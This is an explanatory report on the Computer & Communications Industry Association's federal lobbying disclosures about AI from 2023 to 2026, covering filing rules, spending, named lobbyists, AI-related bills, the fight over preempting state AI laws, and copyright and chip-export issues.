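# Federal lobbying disclosures on AI by the Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association, 2023–2026

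## What is CCIA, and what must it disclose about its lobbying?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington trade association of technology and communications firms. Federal law requires it to report every quarter on its lobbying of Congress and the executive branch, and those reports are the obvious place to look for its lobbying on artificial intelligence. Their level of detail depends on rules that Congress wrote long before AI was a lobbying subject.

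The chief executives of seven companies started CCIA in 1972. Their firms built what later became known as software products for IBM mainframes, according to CCIA (2022). In 1973 and 1974, the association gained open records in the Justice Department's case against IBM and submitted a white paper on the company's conduct. It moved from California to Washington in 1975, according to CCIA's timeline. Its stated purpose today is to promote "open markets, open systems, and open networks", which it now pursues before state governments, the European Union and the United Kingdom as well as in Washington.

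CCIA publishes a list of its members. Google, Amazon and Apple, three companies that develop AI models, have directors on its board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page as of September 2026. Amazon's director is the vice chairman. EchoStar, a satellite and telecoms company, also has a seat. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, names CCIA among the trade associations it belongs to. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, leads the industry side in the fight over federal preemption (displacement) of state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

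### Who must register, and when

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, amended in 2007, covers organisations that employ their own lobbyists and firms that lobby for others. The organisation or firm that files is the "registrant", and the organisation it lobbies for is the "client". CCIA is both registrant and client in its own reports. When CCIA hires an outside firm, that firm is the registrant and CCIA is the client.

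Registration depends on whether anyone counts as a lobbyist. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, explains that the law defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. In its example, a law firm has two lawyers on one account. One makes contacts but spends only 15 per cent of her time on lobbying, and the other spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays it.

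An organisation with in-house lobbyists is also exempt from registering if its lobbying expenses do not exceed $16,000 in a quarter, and a lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500. These thresholds took effect on 1 January 2025. In 2023 and 2024 they were $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The law adjusts them for inflation every four years.

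A registrant must file form LD-1 within 45 days of meeting the tests. This public form identifies the registrant, the client and the people expected to lobby. The registrant then reports its activity on form LD-2 every quarter until it ends the registration, even for quarters with no lobbying. An association with its own lobbyists files one LD-2 a quarter, while an outside firm files a separate one for each client. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, also lists a third form, the LD-203, on which registrants and lobbyists report certain political contributions.

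The LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends, on 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, or on the next business day if the date is not a business day. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gave 21 April as the deadline for the first quarter of 2025, because the 20th was a Sunday. Neither the Clerk nor the Secretary of the Senate can grant an extension.

A trade association's LD-1 must name any "affiliated organisation" that contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. A seat on the association's board can count as taking an active part. The association need not name a company if its public website lists the company as a member or contributor and the LD-1 gives the address of that page, unless the company plans or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk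 of the House suggest 20 per cent control as a rough threshold for this. So if a CCIA filing did not name Google or Amazon, a reader could not infer how much either company pays for or steers the lobbying.

### The quarterly report, field by field

On the LD-2, an outside firm reports its income from the client, and an association reports its lobbying expenses. If the amount is below $5,000, the filer ticks a box and gives no figure. Otherwise, it gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm that earned $5,700 therefore reports $10,000. Rounding can nearly double the reported value of a small contract in this way, though it hardly affects a total of several hundred thousand dollars.

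An association's lobbying expenses include its lobbyists' salaries, overhead, payments to outside firms and the time of staff who help with lobbying without meeting the definition of a lobbyist. If a chief executive who is not a listed lobbyist flies to Washington to press an official, the total includes the ticket, a share of the executive's salary and the time of the assistant who wrote the talking points. The law leaves the method of estimating fairly open. One organisation may ask its staff what share of their time went on lobbying, while another may enter the whole budget of its Washington office, so two associations that do the same amount of lobbying can honestly report different sums.

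Because an association must include what it pays to outside firms in its reported expenses, the same money appears in two filings. For example, a hypothetical association reports $200,000 in expenses for a quarter, including $60,000 paid to a lobbying firm. The firm reports the same $60,000 as income on its own LD-2, which lists the association as client. Adding the two filings gives $260,000, but the total spent is $200,000 because the association's figure already includes the firm's $60,000.

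Membership dues cause a similar overlap between an association and its members. A company that files its own reports must find out what portion of its dues an association spends on lobbying and include that portion in its own expenses. If a member company paid the invented association $30,000 for lobbying, that money would be counted in both the company's total and the association's. Totals for "the tech industry" that add trade associations' spending to that of their own members are therefore inflated.

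#### Methods A and C

A box beside the amount shows the accounting method. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. It counts contacts with covered federal officials (members of Congress, their staff and certain executive branch officials) and the research and planning behind those contacts. It leaves out "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact officials, and the lobbying of state legislatures. However, if state-level staff help prepare a plan meant for use in federal lobbying, their time on it counts.

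Trade associations that calculate their lobbying costs under section 162(e) of the tax code may choose Method C, which uses that section's definitions. The tax definition of lobbying includes state and grassroots lobbying, and the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House forbid filers to subtract those costs from the total. The tax definition also covers fewer executive branch officials than the LDA does, so a filer that uses it may list fewer lobbyists and contacts.

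The difference can be large for an association that works in state capitals, as CCIA does. CCIA's *Team* page lists State Policy Managers for the West and South regions alongside its federal affairs staff, and in September 2026 CCIA led a letter requesting the signing of a California bill, AB 1766. In another invented example, an association spends $150,000 in a quarter on lobbying Congress and $90,000 on lobbying state legislatures. It reports $150,000 under Method A but $240,000 under Method C, on a form that most readers take to cover only federal lobbying. Comparing two associations, or one association's filings over several years, is therefore risky without checking which method's box each filing marks. A filer that elects the tax definitions must use them for a whole calendar year but can switch in January, and the switch would look like a change in spending.

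#### Subjects, contacts and names

The rest of the form describes the lobbying. The filer completes a separate block for each issue code it uses, a three-letter label for a broad subject. Lobbying on AI can fall under several codes. A dispute over training models on copyrighted books would belong under CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks), and a clause about AI in a trade agreement would belong under TRD (trade, except tariffs, which have their own code). A search of a single code will therefore miss some of the record.

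Under each code, the filer describes the specific lobbying issues in a free-text entry. The entry must give the number of any bill the filer lobbied on, but a number alone is not enough, because many bills are long and a client may care about only one provision. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House want an entry that a member of the public can understand without looking anything up, and their model answer gives the bill's number, its name, the relevant title and the provisions at stake. They have limited means of requiring this detail, because their guidance does not have the force of law and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

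The filer then selects from a fixed list the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that its lobbyists contacted. It should choose the most specific agency available. For Congress, it can select only the House, the Senate or both.

The last item is the names of the lobbyists who worked on that issue. An association names only its own employees, and an outside firm names its lobbyists in its own report. When a filer first lists a lobbyist for a client, it must also disclose any covered government post the person held in the previous 20 years. It need not repeat the post in later reports, so anyone tracing a lobbyist's time in government has to check the first filing. Staff who lobby but don't meet the 20 per cent test are not named, although the expense total includes the cost of their lobbying time.

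### What the form leaves out

The LD-2 has no field for the client's position, so two organisations on opposite sides of an AI bill could file identical entries. It has a field for the chamber or agency contacted, but not for the officials whom the lobbyists met. Filers report one dollar figure for the quarter, however many issues they list.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, an essay written at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, Hillier bases an argument on that last gap. Hillier collected LD-2 filings on AI from the Senate's database to see which groups put the most resources into which AI questions, but found that filers bundle their issues together. The main example is a report for the last quarter of 2024 by West Front Strategies, a lobbying firm that Microsoft paid $60,000. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law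 that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Other parts of the report cover antitrust and two patent bills. The filing doesn't show whether the three lobbyists spent most of their time on AI or mentioned it once in passing.

One can conclude from that report only that Microsoft spent between almost nothing and about $60,000 on AI lobbying through this firm in that quarter. Counting the whole sum as AI lobbying gives an upper limit, and many published totals for "AI lobbying" are likely to be upper limits too. The problem should be worse for a general trade association than for a firm on a single contract, because the association's one figure covers everything its staff worked on.

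Searching the text for keywords produces its own errors, as Hillier also found. "Safety" matches both online child protection and the control of dangerous AI systems. "Preemption" was a worse search term because it became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025, and nearly all the earlier filings in that Congress that mentioned it concerned financial institutions. Leaving out loosely related terms such as "competition policy" surely misses some lobbying that bears on AI companies.

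Hillier's essay is based on a few hours' work with scraped data, so its broader impressions deserve less weight than its point about bundling, which anyone can check by opening a filing. One such impression is that big technology companies dominate the flow of information to congressional staff. Despite the bundling, the reports still show who lobbied for whom, roughly how much the client spent in total, and which lobbyists used to work in government. A named bill is better evidence than a named topic because it ties the lobbying to a particular text in a particular quarter. A series of reports can also show when a subject first appears and whether it stays. Hillier could see from the filings, for example, that industry groups lobbied consistently on export controls and copyright.

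### Finding CCIA's reports

CCIA's registrant number is 10332 in the Senate's system and 30839 in the House's. The record that lists CCIA as its own client dates from 14 February 1996. A search by registrant number finds only the reports CCIA filed itself. To find reports filed by its outside firms, you have to search for CCIA as a client, preferably under more than one spelling, because its website sometimes gives the name as "Computer & Communication Industry Association". The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House must keep each report for at least six years after filing, so reports for early 2023 should remain available until at least 2029.

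## How much does CCIA spend, and who lobbies for it?

CCIA paid outside lobbyists $905,000 in 2024, according to its tax return. That is not the amount it reported under the LDA, and no reliable figure was found for its LDA expenses in any quarter from 2023 to 2026. CCIA named one in-house lobbyist in mid-2024 and two by the end of 2025. At least one outside firm lobbied for it in the second quarter of 2026.

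### The quarterly reports

Four of CCIA's own LD-2s from these years are available as text copies. They cover the second quarter of 2024 (*Lobbying Report*, 2024, signed 22 July 2024), the third quarter of 2024 (*Lobbying Report*, 2024, signed 15 October 2024), the last quarter of 2025 (*Lobbying Report*, 2026, signed 20 January 2026) and the second quarter of 2026 (*Lobbying Report*, 2026, signed 18 July 2026). The signing dates indicate the quarters, because an LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends.

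The text copies omit the client's name, but all four carry the Senate number 10332-12, which combines CCIA's registrant number with its number as its own client. Daniel Johnson signed all four, and CCIA's *Daniel Johnson* page lists him as general counsel.

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
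| 2024 | Not found | McMillan | McMillan | Not found |
| 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | McMillan, Marn |
| 2026 | Not found | McMillan, Marn | Not found | Due January 2027 |

The table lists the in-house lobbyists CCIA named in each quarter. It leaves out expenses because the text copies of the reports don't include the amounts. The copies also omit the accounting method and whether a report is an amendment. The Senate's database has the amounts as structured data under registrant 10332.

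Without the amounts, we can't total a year's spending or describe a trend. We also can't test whether CCIA spent more in the first half of 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, because both reports for that period are among those missing.

Figures for large technology companies suggest caution about any such test. Eight of them spent more than $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin's analysis for Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives a total of $71 million for eight companies in all of 2025. If the eight are the same, they spent about as much in the second half of the year as in the first. That doesn't look like a surge around the moratorium, although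 the fight over state AI laws continued after the summer and President Trump signed an order against them in December.

Even a clear rise in CCIA's expenses that spring would not show that the moratorium caused it. Each of the four reports gives a single amount for seven subject codes, including immigration, tax and telecommunications, so that amount could give only an upper limit on CCIA's AI spending.

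### CCIA's tax return

CCIA also files a Form 990, the annual IRS return for most tax-exempt organisations. Siviq's *Computer and Communications Industry*, a page that republishes data from these returns, lists CCIA's revenue as $18.9 million in 2023 and $24.0 million in 2024. The $905,000 in lobbying fees is just under 4 per cent of the 2024 figure.

The fees are a poor substitute for the LDA amount. They leave out the salaries of CCIA's own lobbyists, which LDA expenses include, and they cover state as well as federal lobbying. CCIA's LDA total for 2024 could therefore be higher or lower than $905,000.

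The same return also lists $475,284 in lobbying and political costs that are not tax-deductible. Oddly, this is about half of what CCIA paid to outside lobbyists alone, and Siviq does not explain why. The figure may still help readers interpret the LDA amounts, because Method C and the rules on non-deductible lobbying are both based on section 162(e) of the tax code. If CCIA used Method C in 2024, its four quarterly amounts should total about $475,000. A very different total would suggest that CCIA used Method A or that one of the filings contains a mistake.

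CCIA spent most of its money on things other than lobbying fees. In 2024 it spent $7.3 million on advertising (about eight times its lobbying fees), $2.5 million on lawyers, and $1.5 million on policy studies. It also spent $4.0 million on its work in Europe, which includes "legislative advocacy", economic research, and public events. Its smaller payments included $150,000 to the George Mason University Foundation, partly for "educating policymakers", and $35,000 to sponsor a New York event for the Common Crawl Foundation, which keeps an archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data.

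Little of this would count as lobbying under the LDA's definitions, which exclude grassroots advertising and research not meant for lobbying contacts. The LDA total is therefore probably far below everything CCIA spends to influence policy.

Comparisons with revenue also depend on the year. CCIA's revenue was $13.2 million in 2021, $84.1 million in 2022, and $18.9 million in 2023. It spent nearly all of the 2022 revenue that same year. Lobbying expenses that stayed flat from 2022 to 2023 would have more than quadrupled as a share of revenue.

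### The in-house lobbyists

Brian McMillan appears in all four reports. According to Siviq, McMillan is CCIA's vice president for federal affairs and received $267,653 in pay and benefits in 2024. Michael Marn appears only in the two later reports, so CCIA first listed Marn between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. The reports in between would show the exact quarter, and might also name someone who joined and left in that time. An LD-2 has no field for a lobbyist's job title, and the 2024 tax return doesn't list Marn's pay.

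The column for earlier government posts is blank for both McMillan and Marn. This is weak evidence that neither held one, because a filer has to disclose such posts only when it first lists a lobbyist. McMillan was first listed in or before the second quarter of 2024, and Marn may have been first listed in one of the missing 2025 reports.

CCIA's better-known advocates are not listed as lobbyists. Matt Schruers, the president, does not appear in any of the four reports, despite his leading public role in the argument over preemption. Jonathan McHale, the vice president of digital trade on the 2024 tax return, does not appear even in the trade entries, where CCIA listed McMillan and later Marn. This is probably because neither meets the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbyist.

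The number of names is a poor guide to how much contact CCIA has with officials. In its tax return for 2024, CCIA wrote that its federal affairs team had met 130 federal policymakers and monitored nearly 9,000 bills. The year these figures cover is a little uncertain, because the passage refers to the 119th Congress, which first sat in January 2025. CCIA said the meetings covered subjects including AI, child protection bills, digital replicas and website blocking, but it did not say how many meetings dealt with each.

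In its LD-2 reports for late 2025 and mid-2026, CCIA listed both McMillan and Marn under every subject code, so the reports don't separate the two lobbyists' AI work from the rest or show whether either specialises in AI.

### The outside firms

Kelsay Strategies is the only firm that certainly worked for CCIA recently. It registered CCIA as a client from 1 October 2023. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 20 July, lists Brendan Kelsay as the only lobbyist on the account. Five other firms registered CCIA as a client before 2023.

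| Firm | CCIA a client from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Barnes Group | 15 July 2013 | U.S. Senate registration record |
| Blank Rome Government Relations | 1 November 2017 | U.S. Senate registration record |
| ArentFox Schiff | 14 September 2021 | Registration record |
| Hogan Lovells | 1 April 2022 | U.S. Senate registration record |
| Ballard Partners | 1 December 2022 | U.S. Senate registration record |
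| Kelsay Strategies | 1 October 2023 | Registration record and *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 |

A registration shows when a firm's engagement began. Only the firm's quarterly and termination reports would show whether it was still lobbying for CCIA in 2023 or later, and when it stopped. The 2026 update dates in the Senate's records for all five older firms refer to the firms' own database entries, so they are not evidence of recent work for CCIA.

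ProPublica's *Lobbying by Computer & Communications Industry Association* describes an engagement on four competition bills from 2021. Its lobbyists included Kendrick Meek, who represented a Florida district in the House until 2010, and George Crawford. The bills lapsed when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023, so the engagement is not evidence that either man lobbied for CCIA afterwards.

The text copy of Kelsay's report omits the firm's fee, but CCIA's tax return shows the most it could have been in 2024. The return lists CCIA's five highest-paid contractors, the lowest-paid of which received $279,393. None of the six registered lobbying firms is on the list, so each received at most that amount during the year, or an average of about $70,000 a quarter.

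This makes the $905,000 in lobbying fees harder to account for. If no lobbying firm received more than $279,393, CCIA must have paid at least four of them, and some may have worked only in the states. Otherwise, part of the money went to one of the five contractors on the list. The highest paid was American Global Strategies, which received $900,000 for "policy consulting". CCIA's breakdown of its miscellaneous fees has only $138,671 under that label, so most of the payment must be under another heading. That could be lobbying, but it could equally be strategic consulting, which totals $921,746. The tax return therefore doesn't show whether American Global Strategies lobbied for CCIA.

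### Compared with its members

Google and Amazon both have directors on CCIA's board, and both also lobby the federal government in their own names. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.62 million in 2025, according to Issue One. Amazon spent $17.89 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Each sum is at least 18 times the $905,000 CCIA paid to outside lobbyists, though the comparison is loose because CCIA's figure is for an earlier year and follows different rules.

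The two sources disagree about Alphabet, for which the DeepLearning.AI article gives only $13.10 million. Alphabet files its disclosures through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Fortune, 2026), so the lower figure may omit some filings. Alphabet's spending has continued to rise in 2026. It was $4.13 million in the first quarter, about $400,000 more than a year earlier, and $5.3 million in the second.

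The second-quarter figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which gives a combined total of $41.8 million for 11 companies and "their leading trade associations". That total covers January to June, as the article's text states, although the subheading gives the period as April to June. The individual second-quarter amounts add up to only about $21.5 million.

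Issue One's $41.8 million total does not appear to include CCIA. The only trade associations Issue One names are TechNet, which spent $440,000 in the second quarter, and NetChoice, which spent $60,000. Its first-quarter analysis includes the same two associations. The $71 million total for 2025 covers eight companies and no associations, so neither total is evidence of CCIA's spending. Adding CCIA's expenses to the $41.8 million could count some money twice, since its members' figures may already include part of those expenses through their dues.

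TechNet and NetChoice give some idea of what a technology trade association reports spending on lobbying. Together they accounted for a little over 2 per cent of the second-quarter spending that Issue One itemised. CCIA's spending may well be closer to theirs than to that of its largest members, but the two associations' figures differ too much for either to be a basis for estimating CCIA's.

The numbers of lobbyists differ just as sharply. Alphabet alone paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. CCIA named two of its own employees as lobbyists for the same quarter, and Kelsay brings its total to three. That total is higher if any of the five older engagements was still active.

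## What do the reports say about AI, and which parts of government were contacted?

CCIA reported lobbying on AI in the last quarter of 2025, mostly in general terms. It named five AI-related bills, four about digital copies of people and one about exports of computer chips. It did not mention a moratorium on state AI laws or federal preemption of them, although Congress and the White House were both fighting over preemption that quarter.

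That timing makes CCIA's *Lobbying Report* for the quarter the most useful of the four available for following the dispute. One quarter's report isn't enough to establish when named bills replaced general wording. It is also unknown when AI first appeared in CCIA's reports after the start of 2023, because all four reports for that year are missing.

### The AI entries

AI or a closely related subject appears under four of the seven issue codes. CCIA listed both the House and the Senate under every code.

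| Issue code | Wording related to AI | Agencies contacted |
|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | "Artificial Intelligence" (twice), "Digital Replicas", "Export Controls", three bills | Federal Communications Commission, Copyright Office, US Trade Representative, Patent and Trademark Office, Federal Trade Commission, International Trade Administration |
| CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks) | "generative AI", two bills | Patent and Trademark Office, Copyright Office |
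| TRD (trade) | One bill on chips | US Trade Representative, Federal Trade Commission |
| INT (intelligence) | "Export Controls" | State Department, Commerce Department, White House Office |

Each list of agencies applies to a whole issue code, and the CPI entry has about 30 items, from children's safety to immigration. CCIA probably listed the Federal Communications Commission there because of spectrum policy and the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access, so the listing is not evidence that CCIA discussed AI with the commission. CCIA is more likely to have raised generative AI with the two agencies listed in the copyright entry, which is narrower, though it also covers music licensing and patents. A report from late 2025 cannot show whether CCIA changed the agencies it lobbied when Trump succeeded Biden.

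Studies that count AI lobbying by keyword would treat this report the same as a much more detailed one. The consumer group Public Citizen, for example, searched five years of disclosures for *Generative Influence* (2026), looking for lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, so the words "Artificial Intelligence" alone would be enough to qualify.

### The five bills

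All five bills appear in the report for the last quarter of 2025, but CCIA gave the current number for only one of them.

| Bill | Number in CCIA's report | Number in other records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | H.R. 633 | H.R. 633; became law as S. 146 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request |
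| Intimate Privacy Protection Act | H.R. 8187 | H.R. 9187 (2023–24) | Would have amended Section 230 to deal with cyberstalking, intimate privacy and digital forgeries |
| NO FAKES Act | S. 4875 under CPI; S. 1409 beside it under CPT | S. 1367 and H.R. 2794 (2025) | Would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness |
| "PADRA", probably the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act | None | Not checked | Would have used trademark law against deceptive digital replicas |
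| Chip Security Act | H.R. 2683 | H.R. 3447 and S. 1705 | Would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad |

The *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* confirms the bill number for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but by October 2025 the bill was already law. Trump had signed the Senate version on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms then had a year to set up a system for removing images. CCIA may have been lobbying on how the law would work in practice, or it may have left an old entry in place.

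The Intimate Privacy Protection Act is a clearer case of an outdated entry. *AI Legislation 2025* (2025), a list from the National Organization for Women, gives its number as H.R. 9187, from the Congress that ended in January 2025. CCIA's number is one digit off, and the bill had lapsed nine months before the quarter began.

CCIA also used the NO FAKES Act's number from the previous Congress. Other filers' entries on congress.wiki's *Computer Industry* page show the 2025 numbers. Under the copyright code, CCIA put S. 1409 before and after the act's name, but ProPublica lists that number as the Kids Online Safety Act. A search for the current NO FAKES bill by number would miss CCIA's report.

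The error in the trade entry matters more because it involves two bills that would affect different companies. FDD Action, a group that campaigns on national security, listed the Chip Security Act as H.R. 3447 and S. 1705 for the same quarter, according to the U.S. Senate database. H.R. 2683 appears to be the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud. CCIA could have lobbied on either bill or both. The Chip Security Act mainly concerns companies that sell chips, while the Remote Access Security Act mainly concerns those that rent out computing power.

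The most likely explanation for most of these errors is that CCIA copies its entries from one report to the next and adds to them. That would also explain why "Artificial Intelligence" appears twice in one entry and why the Email Privacy Act still has its 2015 number. A bill's name usually shows which text was lobbied on and in which quarter, but it is a less reliable guide in CCIA's reports.

CCIA also left out bills on which it had taken a public position. On 11 December 2025, it endorsed three online safety bills, H.R. 6289, H.R. 6437 and H.R. 6499, before a House subcommittee considered them. Its report for that quarter doesn't list any of them, though the phrase "Kids online safety/privacy" could cover them. At least one other filer on congress.wiki's page listed all three by number.

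The copyright entry lists "RAIA, S2891", which is most likely the Restoring the America Invents Act, a patent bill from 2021, though someone searching for AI bills could mistake it for one.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the moratorium's text in May 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed it on 22 May as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that removed it.

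Two weeks before that vote, CCIA had announced it was hiring Michael Marn, a former legislative assistant to Blackburn who had worked on technology and telecommunications bills. The late-2025 report, however, lists no earlier government post for Marn. There is no evidence that Marn lobbied Blackburn's office on the moratorium, and CCIA's reports for both quarters of the congressional fight are missing.

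Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order targeted state AI rules, used federal funding to pressure states and required a national framework, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). An executive order can't displace state law the way an act of Congress can, so the administration still needed legislation.

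Both the defence bill attempt and the order fell within the period covered by CCIA's late-2025 report. The report's closest entry to preemption is "Artificial Intelligence", which is broad enough to include it, but nothing else in the report confirms that CCIA meant to include it.

CCIA didn't list the defence bill either. FDD Action's report for the same quarter gives the bill's number and lists dozens of its provisions, including several on military AI. If CCIA had lobbied to put preemption into that bill, it should have given the number too. CCIA may have stayed out of the attempt, or discussed preemption with congressional staff without tying it to a particular bill. Its entry may also have been incomplete, which is plausible given its other errors.

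CCIA reported contact with the White House Office only under the code INT, whose entry covers encryption, "hacking back" and export controls. It reported no such contact under the codes where it mentioned AI by name. Other filers gave more detail, with entries on congress.wiki's page including "Protecting state AI law enforcement" and "White House AI Action Plan; AI Regulation".

#### CCIA's public case

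In October 2025, CCIA answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for examples of rules that hold back AI. It argued that existing law can deal with most aspects of AI and gives businesses certainty. It also said that states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills and that the 200 they had passed could create a patchwork of laws.

CCIA's report for that quarter does not mention the science office. This is not necessarily an omission, because the LDA does not count a written response to a published request for comments as a lobbying contact. CCIA could therefore argue against state laws to the White House in such a response without naming the office on its LD-2.

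CCIA repeated the argument on 20 November, when it released its review of state AI bills and warned that differing rules could affect "innovation, research, and business compliance nationwide". The bills included safety rules for advanced models and restrictions on chatbots.

The number of bills is weak evidence of a patchwork. National Law Review counted about 250 state bills in 2025 on government use of AI, and many of those would place few direct duties on private developers. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that legislators often borrow from other states' bills. Copying should make the laws more alike, though even small differences in definitions or deadlines can be costly for a company operating in all 50 states. Testing CCIA's claim would require comparing the duties in the laws that passed.

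In June 2025, 260 state legislators, from all 50 states and both parties, opposed the moratorium on other grounds. They wrote to Congress that the moratorium would stop states from responding to new problems caused by AI. Congress had not passed a general AI law to replace the state laws that the moratorium would block. This objection is weaker against a federal law that sets its own standards, so the merits of the 2026 proposals depend more on what those standards would require.

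#### The proposals of 2026

McMillan, CCIA's other listed lobbyist, signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) in January. The signature is much better evidence of a position on preemption than the two words in the LD-2, but it doesn't show that McMillan lobbied an official on the subject, and CCIA's report for that quarter is missing.

On 20 March the White House sent Congress a framework that called for preempting state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). Schruers also argued publicly for preemption on CCIA's behalf that year.

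Some of the industry's contact with Congress took place outside CCIA. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The group met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted preemption, including Google, Nvidia and Dell. CCIA would not report meetings that a member such as Google held on its own behalf.

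### Copyright: training data and digital replicas

CCIA's copyright entry lists "generative AI" without further detail, alongside items such as "Copyright Modernization" and "Intermediary Liability", which concerns when platforms are responsible for what their users post. The entry doesn't mention AI training or fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. Fair use largely determines whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted material, which makes up much of the text, images and code they use.

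CCIA explained its views on training data in January 2026, in comments to the US Trade Representative for its Special 301 review. The review is an annual survey of how other countries protect intellectual property. CCIA defended exceptions to copyright as "vital safeguards" for innovation and free expression. It said that AI made them more important and that limits on lawful access to data "risk chilling AI investment". Rights holders, by contrast, often use the review to complain that protection abroad is too weak.

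CCIA has made a related argument in court. Its *Library Items* page lists a brief it filed with Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, supporting the defendants in *Doe v. GitHub*. In that case, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding tool trained on public code, saying it reproduced their code without the required copyright and licence information. Court briefs don't count as lobbying, so this work on AI and copyright would not appear on an LD-2.

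Rights holders reply that developers copy entire works to build commercial products, some of which compete with the originals. They add that developers already buy licences for some training data, so paying is feasible. CCIA's argument about investment doesn't fully answer these points, because a licensing requirement could reduce investment in AI and still be justified if unpaid copying reduced investment in new books, music or journalism by more.

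The report gives more detail on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. Two of the bills CCIA listed would protect people from them. The NO FAKES Act would create a new right over such copies and require platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. The Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act relied on trademark law and focused on copies likely to deceive the public. CCIA's entry doesn't show whether it supported either bill, though a platform company might prefer the narrower trademark approach.

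Some objections to these bills come from outside the technology industry. *Digital Replicas, Part III*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the legislation puts the commercial interests of "Big Tech" and large media companies ahead of small and independent creators. Public Knowledge accepts that the proposals take the harm from fake intimate images seriously, but says they lack basic protections against censorship. A platform that faces penalties for leaving a fake online has a reason to remove lawful parody too. CCIA's members might share the concern about removals but reject the group's criticism of their influence.

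### Trade rules and AI chips

CCIA's trade entry is mainly about foreign regulation of online platforms. It lists proposals in South Korea and Australia, the US trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and the US agreement with Australia. The Chip Security Act is the only item directly related to AI.

Supporters of that act want to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. Chipmakers have warned that built-in tracking could create security weaknesses and put off foreign buyers. No statement of CCIA's position on the bill was found. FDD Action listed several other chip bills for the same quarter, including the GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act, and CCIA named neither. CCIA's lobbying on "Export Controls" could have included them, especially under INT, where it reported contacting the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. But those controls also apply to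 some encryption products, and the same entry lists encryption, so the term may refer to those products instead.

CCIA did not name the American AI Exports Program, a federal effort to sell American AI systems abroad, though another filer on congress.wiki's page did. CCIA reported contacting the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, but only under the long CPI entry. That entry also lists "Digital Trade Barriers", which the contact could just as well have been about.

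CCIA's comments to the US Trade Representative show more clearly what it considers a barrier. In its January 2026 filing, CCIA added a section on AI regulations and licensing mandates in places such as Brazil, India and the European Union. An Indian government committee, for example, had proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access if they paid royalties. Copyright holders could not refuse permission, but developers would lose the chance to train for free. Supporters of the proposal say that individual writers and musicians can't realistically negotiate with every AI company, so a compulsory payment is the practical way to compensate them.

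CCIA also asked to testify at the agency's public hearing on 18 February. Its disclosures for late 2025 already listed the US Trade Representative as a contact under both the computer industry (CPI) and trade (TRD) issue codes, but neither entry mentions foreign AI rules or licensing.
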